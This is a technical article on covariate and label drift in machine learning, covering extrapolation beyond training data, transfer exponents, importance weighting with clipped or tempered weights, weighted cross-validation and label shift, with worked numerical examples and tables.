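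In experiments on six datasets, weighting after compression gave higher average accuracy than weighting with the original features or not weighting at all. On photographs of objects from four sources, accuracy with a learned representation was 68.9% for weighting after compression, 67.2% for weighting with the original features and 66.7% without weighting. But the paper does not report how close the representations came to being sufficient, and it acknowledges that the differences between the photograph collections may not be pure feature drift.

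## Feature values the training data did not cover

Feature drift can make a model's predictions inaccurate even when the model class contains the true relationship and the records include every feature that matters. Training data constrain a model only at the feature values they contain. At other values, the predictions depend on how the model extends the fitted relationship, and a flexible model can extend it in almost any way. So the premise most likely to fail in the argument for ignoring feature drift is the fourth, that the training data determine P(y|x) wherever the new cases fall.

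### One training set, several possible truths

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 in training and uniform between 1 and 2 after the drift. An analyst fits a straight line and a regression tree to unlimited training data without noise. The tree splits the range of x into intervals and predicts the average training label in each. Its last interval has no upper end, so for every x above 1 the tree predicts the average label of the training cases just below 1. A random forest averages many trees, so it does the same.

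If the label is x or x², the tree's prediction beyond the training range is about 1. The mean squared errors are:

| True relationship | Model | Training error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | Straight line | 0 | 0 |
| y = x | Tree | about 0 | 0.33 |
| y = x² | Straight line | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
| y = x² | Tree | about 0 | 2.53 |

When the true curve is x², the line's error grows by a factor of about 240. In the earlier example of a line fitted to this curve, the error grew by a factor of five, but the new cases there stayed between 0 and 1. The tree does even worse, although it follows either curve almost perfectly within the training range. It follows a curve by cutting the range into ever smaller intervals, which it can't do where it has no training cases.

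The line beats the tree under both true relationships only because both keep rising beyond x = 1. If instead y = x up to 1 and y = 1 from there on, as when a drug reaches its full effect at a certain dose, the tree's deployment error is about 0 and the line's is 0.33. This relationship is identical to y = x between 0 and 1, so no amount of data from that range can show which model will fail, and the analyst needs knowledge of the drug to choose between them.

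As with the earlier cubic curves, a larger model class can make the errors worse. Suppose the truth is y = x, the labels have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 1,000 training cases. Every class in the next table contains the truth. The trace formula of Ge and colleagues gives these approximate excess errors:

| Model class | No drift | After the drift to [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
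| Straight lines | 0.00002 | 0.00014 |
| Quadratic curves | 0.00003 | 0.0026 |
| Cubic curves | 0.00004 | 0.059 |
| Fourth-degree curves | 0.00005 | 1.5 |

After the drift, each additional power of x multiplies the error by roughly twenty, and the fourth-degree curve predicts much worse than the tree's constant. More training data would help these models, because each has a fixed number of coefficients and enough data determine them all. More data from [0, 1] would never help a model class that allows any continuous curve.

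### Sparse coverage and no coverage

The support of a distribution is the set of feature values it can produce. The training data do not cover new cases that fall outside the support of the training distribution, and they give only sparse coverage of regions inside it where training cases are rare.

More data can fix sparse coverage but not a complete lack of coverage. With the earlier training density 2(1 − x), which falls to zero at x = 1, only 1% of training cases lie above 0.9 and one in 10,000 lies above 0.99. But the gap between x = 1 and the nearest training case still shrinks as the data grow, from about 0.03 with 1,000 cases to about 0.003 with 100,000. If the training cases are instead uniform between 0 and 1 and a new case arrives at 1.5, the nearest training case is at least 0.5 away, however much data there is.

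*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) defines pure feature drift as a change in which a single function gives the probability of the label at each x under both distributions. If the two supports do not overlap, such a function always exists, because one can join the old probabilities on one region to the new probabilities on the other. Any change then counts as pure feature drift, even if the label's probability rises with x in the old region and falls with x in the new one. To learn anything about the new region from the old one, an analyst has to assume more about the function, such as that it is a straight line or a smooth curve.

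Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, face this ambiguity when they measure drift severity. Their measure is the percentage of feature space where the correct class changes, and they count a region as changed if it was empty before the drift and contains cases afterwards. On this measure, the virtual drifts in their two simulated data streams changed 23% to 35% of the space. SEA, one of their streams with real drift, has similar figures of 24% to 50%, but there the correct class changed in regions that already contained cases.

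The plots show two ways a classifier can fail in a region of feature values where cases have only begun to appear. Dynse, which keeps a pool of classifiers and picks one for each new case, had extended one class too far into areas where there had been no cases, so part of what it had learned was wrong. IGMM-CD, which represents each class by bell-shaped clusters around the cases seen so far, had learned almost nothing false but had no cluster yet where the new cases appeared.

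For models of the second type, Oliveira and colleagues recommend adding clusters and keeping the old ones, because discarding everything would lose knowledge that is still correct. This is good advice if cases still occur in the old region, but it assumes that someone supplies correct labels for the new cases.

### A simulation with ten seasons

Hornung and colleagues simulated gradual drift to test whether the usual methods of estimating a model's error are accurate for future cases. The label was a constant plus 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ plus normal noise, and two other features had no effect on it. They divided time into ten seasons, using the first eight for training and the last two as the future. In the settings with pure feature drift, the averages of x₁, x₂ and x₃ moved steadily through all ten seasons while the relationship between features and label stayed the same. In other settings, the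 constant and the amount of noise changed too.

They fitted linear models and random forests to 100, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 training cases. They estimated each model's error by cross-validation, holding out a random eighth of the training cases at a time. Then they measured the actual error at several points from the end of the eighth season to the end of the tenth, using 200,000 cases.

In most settings with drift, cross-validation underestimated future error. The exception was linear models under pure feature drift, but even there the estimates for random forests were too low. Cross-validation tests a forest on cases from the same eight seasons as its training cases, so it does not measure how well the forest predicts outside those seasons. Hornung and colleagues conclude that the literature's lack of concern about feature drift may not be justified.

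The number of training cases made no notable difference to these results. This is expected when coverage is poor, because additional cases from the first eight seasons mostly have feature values that are already common in the training data.

Very sparse coverage is in practice the same as no coverage. The features in this simulation were normally distributed, so any value was possible. But a value more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million cases, so a training set of 3,000 will almost certainly not contain one.

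Hornung and colleagues also tried two methods that keep the data in time order. Time-series cross-validation repeatedly trains on all seasons so far and tests on the next one. Its error estimates were also too optimistic in most settings. With little or no drift they were too pessimistic, because the early models were trained on very few cases. Training on the first seven seasons and testing only on the eighth gave mostly unbiased estimates for the period right after the eighth, though the estimates varied a lot when data were scarce. The actual error often rose quickly after that period. Leaving out a season between training and testing gave realistic estimates for somewhat later cases in many settings.

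Linear models did better in the simulation because the true relationship was linear. If the label had depended on x₁², they would also have failed outside the training range. Hornung and colleagues say that when the true effects are curved, a linear extrapolation gets worse the further it goes. But they also report some support for simple models from research on spatial data, where simpler methods tend to predict better outside the area the data cover. This may be because many relationships in nature keep roughly the same form beyond the observed data, or because flexible methods predict so badly there that almost any other method does better.

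### What sparse coverage costs a flexible model

Ge and colleagues' result for correctly specified models holds without a limit on the density ratio, because a fixed number of parameters determines the predictions everywhere. Nonparametric models have no fixed number of parameters and can become more detailed as the data grow. The simplest is the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the average label of the k training cases closest to x. Averaging more cases reduces the effect of noise but includes cases further from x, where the true average label may differ. Accuracy at x therefore depends on how many training cases lie nearby.

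The easiest case is when the density ratio never exceeds some number B. The training distribution is then a mixture in which one component, with weight 1/B, is the deployment distribution. With B = 10 and 10,000 training cases, about 1,000 of them are effectively a sample from the deployment distribution, although we cannot tell which ones.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, prove bounds consistent with this for kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty λ on the curve's roughness. If the class contains the true curve and λ is well chosen, n training cases give about the accuracy that n/B cases would give without drift, apart from a logarithmic factor. No other method has much better worst-case accuracy. Choosing λ requires knowing B but nothing else about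 the drift.

The best penalty is often smaller than it would be without drift. For one common type of kernel, when B = 8, the best λ is half its value without drift, and the error with that λ is four times as large as without drift. A penalty tuned to the training cases smooths the curve too much, because errors in regions with few training cases hardly affect the training average.

Ma and colleagues also examine plain least squares with a fixed limit on roughness. Without drift, it does as well as kernel ridge regression. With drift, it can do worse, even when the limit equals the roughness of the true curve, which is the smallest limit that allows that curve. Least squares picks the curve that fits best under the training distribution, and that curve can be far from the best fit for the new cases.

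Flexible models can also be misspecified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fitting smooth functions when the true function is not smooth. Kernel ridge regression then converges to the best approximation for the training distribution, as the straight line did, so the n/B rule no longer holds.

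### When the density ratio has no limit

Often the density ratio has no upper limit, because the training density falls to zero somewhere that new cases still occur. Kpotufe and Martinet describe how thin the coverage gets with a number γ, the transfer exponent. Write B(x, r) for the set of feature values within a distance r of x, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. Then γ is the smallest number for which

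P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · Q(B(x, r)) · r^γ

holds at every x where new cases occur and for every r, with some positive constant C. The inequality compares the share of training cases near x with the share of new cases near x. If γ = 0, the two shares stay in proportion however closely one looks. If γ is large, training cases become scarce much faster than new cases as the neighbourhood shrinks.

They study classification with two labels and prove that the nearest-neighbour method achieves the best possible rate. Suppose there is one feature, and the probability of a positive label changes smoothly and crosses 1/2 at a steady slope. The excess error then falls like n^(−2/(3 + γ)) as the number of training cases n grows. When some labelled new cases are available too, their result also shows how many of those the old cases are worth. Ignoring constant factors, the figures are:

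| Coverage | γ | Extra data needed to cut the excess error to a tenth | Value of a million old cases, in new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded density ratio | 0 | 32 times as much | 1,000,000 |
| Training density falls like the distance to a point | 1 | 100 times as much | 32,000 |
| Training density falls like the cube of that distance | 3 | 1,000 times as much | 1,000 |
| None in some region | ∞ | No amount is enough | Almost none |

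The exponent γ depends on the direction of the drift. If engineers calibrate a sensor at every combination of temperature and humidity and use it at a single humidity, γ is 1, because the new cases lie on a line within the square of training cases. If they calibrate it at one humidity and use it at every humidity, γ is infinite.

Even a learner that knows both feature distributions exactly cannot improve on these rates. Collecting more unlabelled new cases can therefore show where coverage is poor, but it can't improve the rate. Labelling new cases can, and Kpotufe and Martinet give a procedure for choosing which ones to label. A new case does not need a label if at least k of the 2k cases nearest to it, old and new, already have one. The procedure does not require knowledge of γ, and it will probably request no labels at all when there are enough old data for the drift in question.

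### Averages instead of worst points

The transfer exponent's condition must hold at every point, so it can make a drift look worse than it is when coverage is thin in only one spot, which affects few new cases. *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* (Pathak, Ma and Wainwright, 2022) instead compares the two distributions with an average over neighbourhoods of a given size. For smooth regression functions, this gives faster guaranteed convergence rates than the transfer exponent does.

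Both measures break down when features have no upper limit, as incomes or insurance claims may not. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, notes that they then become infinite, and proposes one that can stay finite:

T(t) = E_Q[p(X)^(−t)]

Here p is the training density, and the average is over the new cases. Each new case in a region where p is small adds a large term, and a higher t makes that term larger. Let t* be the value of t above which T(t) is infinite. If there is one feature, and the true function is bounded and has limited slope, the excess squared error falls roughly like n^(−t*) or n^(−2/3), whichever is slower.

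For example, suppose a claim in the training data exceeds x thousand with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, so only one training claim in 10,000 exceeds 100,000. After the drift, the probability is 1/x, so one new claim in 100 exceeds 100,000. Then t* = 1/3, and cutting the excess error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with about 32 times without the drift. If large claims instead become rarer, with a probability of 1/x⁴, t* is 4/3 and the rate is no slower than without drift.

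Old and new data together can also give a lower error than either alone. Zamolodtchikov shows that this can happen when one sample covers the extremes well and the other is large enough to be more accurate elsewhere. In one case, a million old claims and a hundred million new ones would each give the same error alone, and using both would cut that error to about a third, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theory excludes some important distributions, because its regularity condition fails for normal distributions and for densities that fall smoothly to zero at a point, such as those in the table above.

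### When many models fit equally well

Training data can cover every value of each feature but miss some combinations of values. Suppose two features are always equal in training, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is x₁. The model w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ fits perfectly for every w. After the drift, each feature is still uniform between 0 and 1, but they vary independently. The mean squared error becomes (1 − w)²/6, which is zero if w = 1 and about 0.17 if w = 0. Checking each feature's distribution separately would not detect this drift.

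When gradient descent fits the two coefficients, adjusting them in small steps that reduce the training error, their starting values determine w. The two features are always equal in the training data, so both coefficients get the same adjustment and the difference between them never changes. Starting values of 0.3 and −0.1 lead to w = 0.7, and starting values of −0.2 and 0.4 lead to w = 0.2. The two models have the same training error and would have the same error on any held-out data from the training distribution, but after the drift their errors are 0.015 and 0.107.

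Neural networks also start from random values, and they have far more coefficients that the training data do not determine. If cows in a photo collection always stand on grass and camels always stand on sand, a network can tell them apart by the animal or by the ground. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) compared networks that differed only in their random starting values. They performed about equally well on ordinary test data but differently on tests that imitated real use.

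Larger models still seem to cope better with feature drift, as they did in several studies from 2019 to 2021 that Gogolashvili and colleagues review. Like Ge and colleagues, they argue that a larger class of models comes closer to containing the true relationship between features and labels. This explanation is plausible where training cases exist, but it can't account for good predictions in regions without any. A network that predicts well there must be extending the pattern correctly because of its architecture, its training procedure or related data it was trained on earlier.

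Image classification is a good place to look for such effects because the picture largely determines the label, so noise should be small. Ma and colleagues cite it as an application where feature drift is a natural assumption. When accuracy falls on new pictures, a better classifier could therefore in principle recover most of the loss.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures. The classifiers that had done best on the old pictures generally also did best on the new ones, so the drift lowered the scores but did not much change which model to choose. Pathak and colleagues used this comparison to introduce a talk on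 their measure of feature drift.

Those classifiers are now several generations old, and their losses are a poor guide to current models. Developers have since trained models on much larger and more varied collections of pictures, which cover many cases that the earlier training data missed. Old test sets are also harder to interpret now, because a new model may have been trained on the same pictures or very similar ones.

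*When to Trust a PFN* provides more recent evidence for tabular data. Accuracy held up fairly well on four datasets despite clear feature drift. But a detector can easily distinguish two samples that cover the same region of feature space in different proportions, so these results do not show how the models behave in regions with no training cases.

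## When reweighting the training data helps

If a model's form is wrong and the new cases fall where training cases are rare, the analyst can use importance weighting, which makes those rare cases count for more in the fit. This requires an estimate of how much more or less common each feature value has become, but no labels from the deployment distribution.

### From training loss to deployment risk

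The weight of a training case is its density ratio, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). For a model f chosen in advance, the expected weighted loss of a training case is

Σ P(x) P(y|x) w(x) L(y, f(x)) = Σ Q(x) P(y|x) L(y, f(x)) = R_Q(f)

In the first step, P(x) cancels. The second step relies on pure feature drift, under which P(y|x) also describes the new cases. The average weighted loss over the training cases is therefore an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk: it is right on average over repeated samples. This works for any loss and any model if every feature value among the new cases could also have occurred in training.

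In the hospital where emergency admissions rose from 20% to 80% of patients, each old emergency patient gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each planned admission a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The rule for predicting long stays was wrong for 30% of emergency patients and 5% of the others, so its weighted error is

0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 25%

This is the true error after the drift, and it uses only old labels. But with 100 old patients the estimate is imprecise, because nearly all the information comes from about twenty emergency patients. Its standard deviation is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for an estimate from 100 labelled new patients.

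### Shimodaira's weighted likelihood

Hidetoshi Shimodaira used the same weights to fit models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). His estimator is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) × [−log p_θ(y_i|x_i)]

Weighted maximum likelihood with all weights equal to 1 is ordinary maximum likelihood. When the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation under the training distribution, as White described. Reweighting makes it converge to the best approximation under the deployment distribution instead.

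In the straight-line example, the label is x², the training density is 2(1 − x) and the deployment density is 2x, so the weights are x/(1 − x). With unlimited data, weighted least squares returns the line 1.2x − 0.3, and the mean squared error on the new cases falls from 1/60 to 1/300. The remaining 1/300 is the class gap, which no reweighting of the data can remove while the model is a straight line.

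Weighting also prevents the worst-case failure that Amortila and colleagues constructed, in which least squares selects a function that is badly wrong in the 4% of the feature range where all new cases fall. The weights are 25 in that region and 0 elsewhere, so only the relevant errors count, but the fit ignores 96% of the training data. The labels in that example are coin flips, and it takes about 1,200 training cases for the better function's expected advantage to reach two standard errors.

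If the model is correctly specified, the weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same parameters, and the weights only add variance. According to Ge and colleagues, Shimodaira proved that in this case the unweighted fit is the best of the weighted likelihood estimators in very large samples.

Weighting can make a fit much less accurate, as in the earlier regression with ten features and 1,000 training cases. When the mean of the features moves by a distance of 1, the excess squared error is about 0.011 for the ordinary fit and, according to the large-sample formula, about 0.031 for the weighted fit. When the mean moves by 3, the weighted fit would need more than 5,000 times as many cases as the ordinary fit to be equally accurate.

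### How large weights add variance

For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues prove that the weighted fit's excess risk, measured against the best member of the class for the new cases, is with high probability at most of the order of

Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) / n

apart from a logarithmic factor. The matrix H_w describes how steeply the expected log loss curves upwards over the new cases, as I_T did in their bound for correctly specified models. G_w measures how much individual cases pull the parameters about. It is an average over the training cases in which each case's contribution is multiplied by w², so a case with ten times the weight contributes a hundred times as much.

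Unlike the result for ordinary maximum likelihood, the theorem assumes that the density ratio has an upper limit, and the number of training cases required depends on that limit.

Their claim that the weighted fit is optimal is also much narrower. They prove that, for at least one combination of feature distributions, true relationships and model class, no method can improve on the weighted fit's worst case by more than a constant factor. They chose that combination carefully for the proof, and they say that this lower bound is weaker than the one for correctly specified models. The proof does not establish whether weighting is the best method for any particular misspecified model.

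The straight-line example falls outside the theorem, because x/(1 − x) has no upper limit. Even the average squared weight is infinite:

∫ 2(1 − x) [x/(1 − x)]² dx = ∫ 2x²/(1 − x) dx = ∞

In a typical sample of 100 cases, the largest weight is about 11, roughly a tenth of the total. But about one sample in a hundred contains a case above x = 0.99. That case has a weight of at least 99, about the expected total for all 100 cases, so the fitted line passes close to its noisy label.

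The weighted line still converges to 1.2x − 0.3, but its excess error shrinks like log(n)/n instead of 1/n. This slowdown is mild, and it would be worse if the density ratio took extreme values more often.

### Weaker weights

One remedy is to replace w(x) with w(x)^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary fit, and λ = 1 gives the fully weighted one. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, present the exponent as a way to trade consistency against stability. If the model is misspecified, any exponent below 1 generally leaves some bias, because the fit no longer converges to the best approximation for the new cases. In return, the largest weights shrink the most, so that with λ = 1/2 a weight of 100 becomes 10.

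In the straight-line example, any exponent below 1 makes the variance finite. With λ = 1/2, the line converges to x − 0.1875, which removes four fifths of the avoidable error. Another remedy, clipping, replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. Clipping at 9 affects only cases with x above 0.9, and the line then converges to about 1.14x − 0.27.

If the labels have noise with variance 1, the approximate excess errors on the new cases, relative to the true curve, are:

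| Weights | 100 training cases | 1,000 | 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.0167 |
| Exponent 1/2 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.0060 |
| Clipped at 9 | 0.085 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.0036 |

With 100 cases, both kinds of weights make the predictions worse. Weights with an exponent of 1/2 begin to help at about 180 cases. With 1,000 cases, both kinds nearly halve the error, but adding the missing x² term instead of weighting would reduce it further, to 0.009. Weighting is therefore most useful when the analyst doesn't know what is wrong with the model, or needs to keep it simple for other reasons.

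### Choosing the strength of the weights

The best exponent depends on the noise, the size of the drift and the degree of misspecification, and the analyst usually doesn't know these. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't help to choose it, because it tests each fit on held-out training cases and so favours the fit that predicts best under the old distribution.

Sugiyama and colleagues therefore multiply the loss of each held-out case by its density ratio. If the analyst holds out one case at a time, the model depends only on the other n − 1 cases, so the identity above applies as it would to a model chosen in advance. The weighted estimate is unbiased for the risk of a model fitted to n − 1 cases, whatever the loss or the fitting method. Hornung and colleagues' estimate is similar, but it divides each test case's loss by the case's probability of selection.

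Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method by fitting a straight line to a wavy curve. The training features were centred on 1, and the new ones were centred on 2 with half the spread. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 150 training cases and used ten-fold cross-validation to choose an exponent from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

| How the exponent was chosen | Average squared error on new cases |
|---|---|
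| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 |
| Weighted cross-validation | 0.077 |
| Smallest error on the new cases themselves | 0.069 |

Noise accounts for 0.0625 of each figure, so weighted cross-validation removed about 95% of the avoidable error that ordinary cross-validation left. Estimating the two densities from data, using 100 unlabelled new cases, made the results only slightly worse. But this problem had a single feature, and densities are much harder to estimate with many features.

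Weighted validation can be useful even when weighted fitting is not. Some critics argue that a sufficiently flexible model makes weighting unnecessary, but Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) reply in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that too much flexibility makes a model's predictions unstable. The analyst therefore has to choose how flexible the model should be, and an unweighted comparison of the candidates is biased under feature drift.

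A newer paper, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fits a linear model with each of several exponents from 0 to 1 and averages the fits instead of choosing a single exponent. It decides how much each fit counts by comparing the averaged predictions for the new cases with those of the fully weighted fit, which has little bias but a lot of noise. It then adds a penalty for the noise that the two sets of predictions share.

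When the linear model is misspecified, the error of the averaged fit approaches the error of the best possible average of the candidates. When the model is correctly specified and the penalty grows with the sample size, nearly all the weight goes to exponents near 0. Both proofs assume a bounded density ratio.

The paper also tests the method on American birth records. It predicts birth weight from characteristics of the mother and the pregnancy, using births in 2016 for training and births in 2024 as the new cases. For each of 1,000 random samples, it calculates how far each method's squared error exceeds that of the best of the ten methods tried. The average differences, in square kilograms, are:

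| Training cases | Averaged exponents | Exponent chosen by weighted cross-validation | No weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0103 | 0.0110 | 0.0112 | 0.0142 |
| 100 | 0.0022 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0035 |
| 150 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |

Averaging did best at every sample size, though its advantage was small. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at each of the four sizes, as one would expect in small samples, where large weights add variance. Weighting might do better with larger samples, as it did in the straight-line example. How birth weight depends on the recorded features may also have changed in eight years, which weighting would not correct.

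### Estimating a ratio without an upper limit

Analysts usually have to estimate the density ratio from unlabelled cases, which is difficult where the ratio becomes very large. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate an easier quantity, the ratio of the deployment density to the density of a mixture of old and new cases. If the mixture contains equal shares of both, this relative ratio is

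φ(x) = 2w(x) / (w(x) + 1)

φ(x) can never exceed 2, however large w(x) becomes. In the straight-line example the mixture is uniform, so φ(x) is simply 2x, which is much easier to estimate than w(x), which rises towards infinity. The method then cuts off estimates of φ(x) that come too close to 2 and converts the rest back with w = φ/(2 − φ).

Liu and colleagues use the resulting weights in kernel regression and prove that the weighted regression learns at a nearly optimal rate if the number of unlabelled cases grows fast enough relative to the number of labelled ones. In their result, the density ratio can be unbounded, but the average of the ratio raised to some power above 2 must be finite. The weights x/(1 − x) fail this condition too, since even the average of their squares is infinite.

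### When kernel methods need weights

Kernel ridge regression can fit a far wider range of curves than linear regression can, but Gogolashvili and colleagues show that whether it needs weights depends on what the kernel can represent. With any set of weights, the training data act like a sample from some feature distribution, and the fitted curve converges to the best approximation under that distribution. Their bound on the error has two parts: one that shrinks as data accumulate, and the distance between this approximation and the best approximation for the new cases.

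If the class contains the true function, that distance is zero for every choice of weights. The analyst can then choose weights to reduce the variance, and equal weights are a reasonable choice. If the class does not contain the true function, only weighting by the density ratio is guaranteed to lead to the right approximation. This can happen with polynomials of a fixed degree and with additive models, which sum separate effects of the features and so miss interactions.

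In the simulations, the training features were centred on 0 and the new ones on 1.5. The fits used a Gaussian kernel, which favours very smooth curves. The unweighted fit, at its best penalty, was slightly better when the true curve rose smoothly, but the weighted fit was better when the curve was almost a step.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the second result. A Gaussian kernel can approximate a step as closely as one likes, so there is no single best approximation for the fit to converge to. The benefit presumably comes from limited data and a penalty on roughness, which force the fit to smooth the step somewhere. Weights make the fit follow the data more closely where the new cases fall. In kernel ridge regression, giving a case a weight of w has the same effect as dividing the penalty at that case by w.

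Gogolashvili and colleagues also prove that clipping can bring the learning rate close to what it would be without drift, even if the density ratio is unbounded. The clipping threshold must rise with the sample size at a suitable rate, and the ratio must not take extreme values too often. The convergence result in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* relies on the same kind of clipping.

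### Neural networks

In 2019, Byrd and Lipton trained neural networks with weighted losses. Gogolashvili and colleagues report that these weights had an effect early in training, which faded once the network had separated the two classes. The weights depended on the label rather than the features, so this wasn't a direct test of density-ratio weighting.

The finding has the same explanation for both kinds of weights. When a model fits every training label almost perfectly, the loss at every case is close to zero, and multiplying it by a weight leaves it close to zero. In kernel ridge regression, the weights change the penalty at each case, so they also stop mattering as the overall penalty shrinks to zero and the curve passes through every label.

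This suggests that the result depends on how closely a model fits its training data, not on whether it is a neural network. Weights can still matter if a penalty, early stopping or limited capacity prevents a perfect fit. In 2021, Xu and colleagues explained the fading effect theoretically, but also proved a bound that suggests weighting can still help.

In more recent experiments, Jiao and colleagues and *TILT* found gains from correcting for feature drift, but neither showed that weighting would improve a large network trained until it fits every label.

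### What weighting cannot correct

Reweighting can't make up for a lack of training cases in a region where new cases fall. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 in training and between 0.5 and 1.5 afterwards. Training cases below 0.5 get a weight of 0 and those above it a weight of 1, but half of the new cases lie above 1, where there are no training cases to weight, so the weighted loss leaves them out. The weights average 0.5 instead of 1, which is a warning sign, but some methods of estimating the ratio hide it by forcing the average to be 1. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore describe their setting as "weak" extrapolation, in which the region of interest contains a few training cases.

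Weighting doesn't correct label drift either, because the old cases were labeled before the change. Suppose the hospital's share of emergency patients rises to 80%, and faster treatment cuts the share of emergency patients who stay longer than a week from 70% to 40%. The rule still predicts a long stay for all emergency patients and is now wrong for 60% of them, so its overall error is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 60% = 49%. The weighted estimate from the old patients would still be 25%.

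## When label drift and full concept drift do harm

Like reweighting, adding more old records would not help the hospital with faster treatment, because they all predate the change. Even a model that perfectly matches the true label distribution at every x will stop matching it when P(y|x) changes, however flexible it is and however much old data it was trained on.

The cause may be a change in the world, as when a new tax law alters which taxpayers count as compliant, an example from Webb and colleagues, or it may be an unrecorded feature. For a yes-or-no label, the excess squared error of a model that was exactly right before the drift is

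Σ Q(x) [Q(y=1|x) − P(y=1|x)]²

This is positive whenever P(y|x) changes for cases that still occur, so label drift always makes such a model's probabilities worse than they could be. But many models only need to get a decision right, and the same decision can remain right even when the probability it is based on changes a lot.

### A prediction of 90%

Suppose that for some kind of case the label is 1 with probability 0.9, and a model gives exactly that probability. Predicting 1 is the best decision, and it is wrong 10% of the time. If the true probability then changes and the model doesn't, the results are:

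| New probability of label 1 | Error of the old decision | Lowest possible error | Excess squared error of the old probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1% | 0.008 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 0.04 |
| 0.51 | 49% | 49% | 0.15 |
| 0.49 | 51% | 49% | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 0.25 |

If the probability that the label is 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the error rate triples from 10% to 30%, but predicting 1 is still the best decision. The model's estimate of 0.9 is now too high by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error. If the probability falls to 0.4, predicting 1 is wrong 60% of the time, while predicting 0 would be wrong only 40% of the time.

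At a probability of 0.49, the old decision is no longer the best one, but it is only two percentage points less accurate than the alternative, because both labels are almost equally likely. The loss of accuracy depends on how far the new probability is past the threshold, not on how far it moved. A fall to 0.4 reduces accuracy by 20 points whether the old probability was 0.9 or 0.55.

Label drift can also lower the error. At 0.99, the old decision is almost always right, although the model's predicted probability is less accurate than before.

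The threshold matters here, as it does for the hospital's reserved beds. Someone who acts only when the probability is above 80% should stop acting when it falls to 70%. A lender who sets interest rates using the old probability of repayment would charge enough to cover defaults by 10% of borrowers, but 30% would default.

### Where P(y|x) changes, and for how many cases

Let q(x) be the new probability of label 1. With a threshold of 1/2, the avoidable classification error is

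Σ Q(x) |2q(x) − 1|

where the sum runs over the feature values at which the old decision is no longer the best. A change adds to this sum only if it reverses the best decision, and it adds more if the new probability is far from 1/2 or if the cases are common.

The hospital's rule predicts a short stay for planned admissions and a long one for emergencies. Here are three ways in which the frequency of long stays might change:

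| Change in the frequency of long stays | Share of emergencies | Error of the old rule | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Planned admissions, from 5% to 15% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Emergencies, from 70% to 40% | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| Emergencies, from 70% to 40% | 80% | 49% | 33% |

The change among planned admissions is pure label drift and affects four fifths of the patients. It nearly doubles the error, but retraining would produce the same rule. The change among emergencies affects a fifth of the patients and raises the error less, but four points of the new error are avoidable.

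In the last row the mix of patients has changed too, so this is a full concept drift. The avoidable error is now 16 points, because the patients whose best prediction has changed are four times as common. If the share of emergencies had fallen to 5% instead, the avoidable error would have been one point, and the total error would have been lower than before the drift.

Webb and colleagues say that the scope of a label drift, the share of feature values it affects, influences how easy the drift is to detect and how much of the model needs updating. If only emergencies have changed, the old records of planned admissions are still valid, so the hospital needs new labels only for emergencies.

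Scope is much less useful for judging harm, because it is measured by how many feature values are affected, not how many cases. A change at a single value can ruin a model if most cases have that value. In the earlier example, where a third of the labels flipped at random, the change affected every value but every decision stayed right.

### Label shift and its correction

Label shift usually changes P(y|x) at many feature values at once, but the change is regular, so it is easier to correct than other label drift. Suppose a medical test gives the right result for 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and for 90% of people without it (its specificity). If 10% of people have the disease, then out of 1,000 people, 90 sick people and 90 healthy people test positive, so someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the disease. If the prevalence rises to 30%, 270 sick people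 and 70 healthy people test positive, and the chance rises to 270/340, or 79%.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who test positive | 18% | 34% |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 50% | 79% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Share of wrong results | 10% | 10% |

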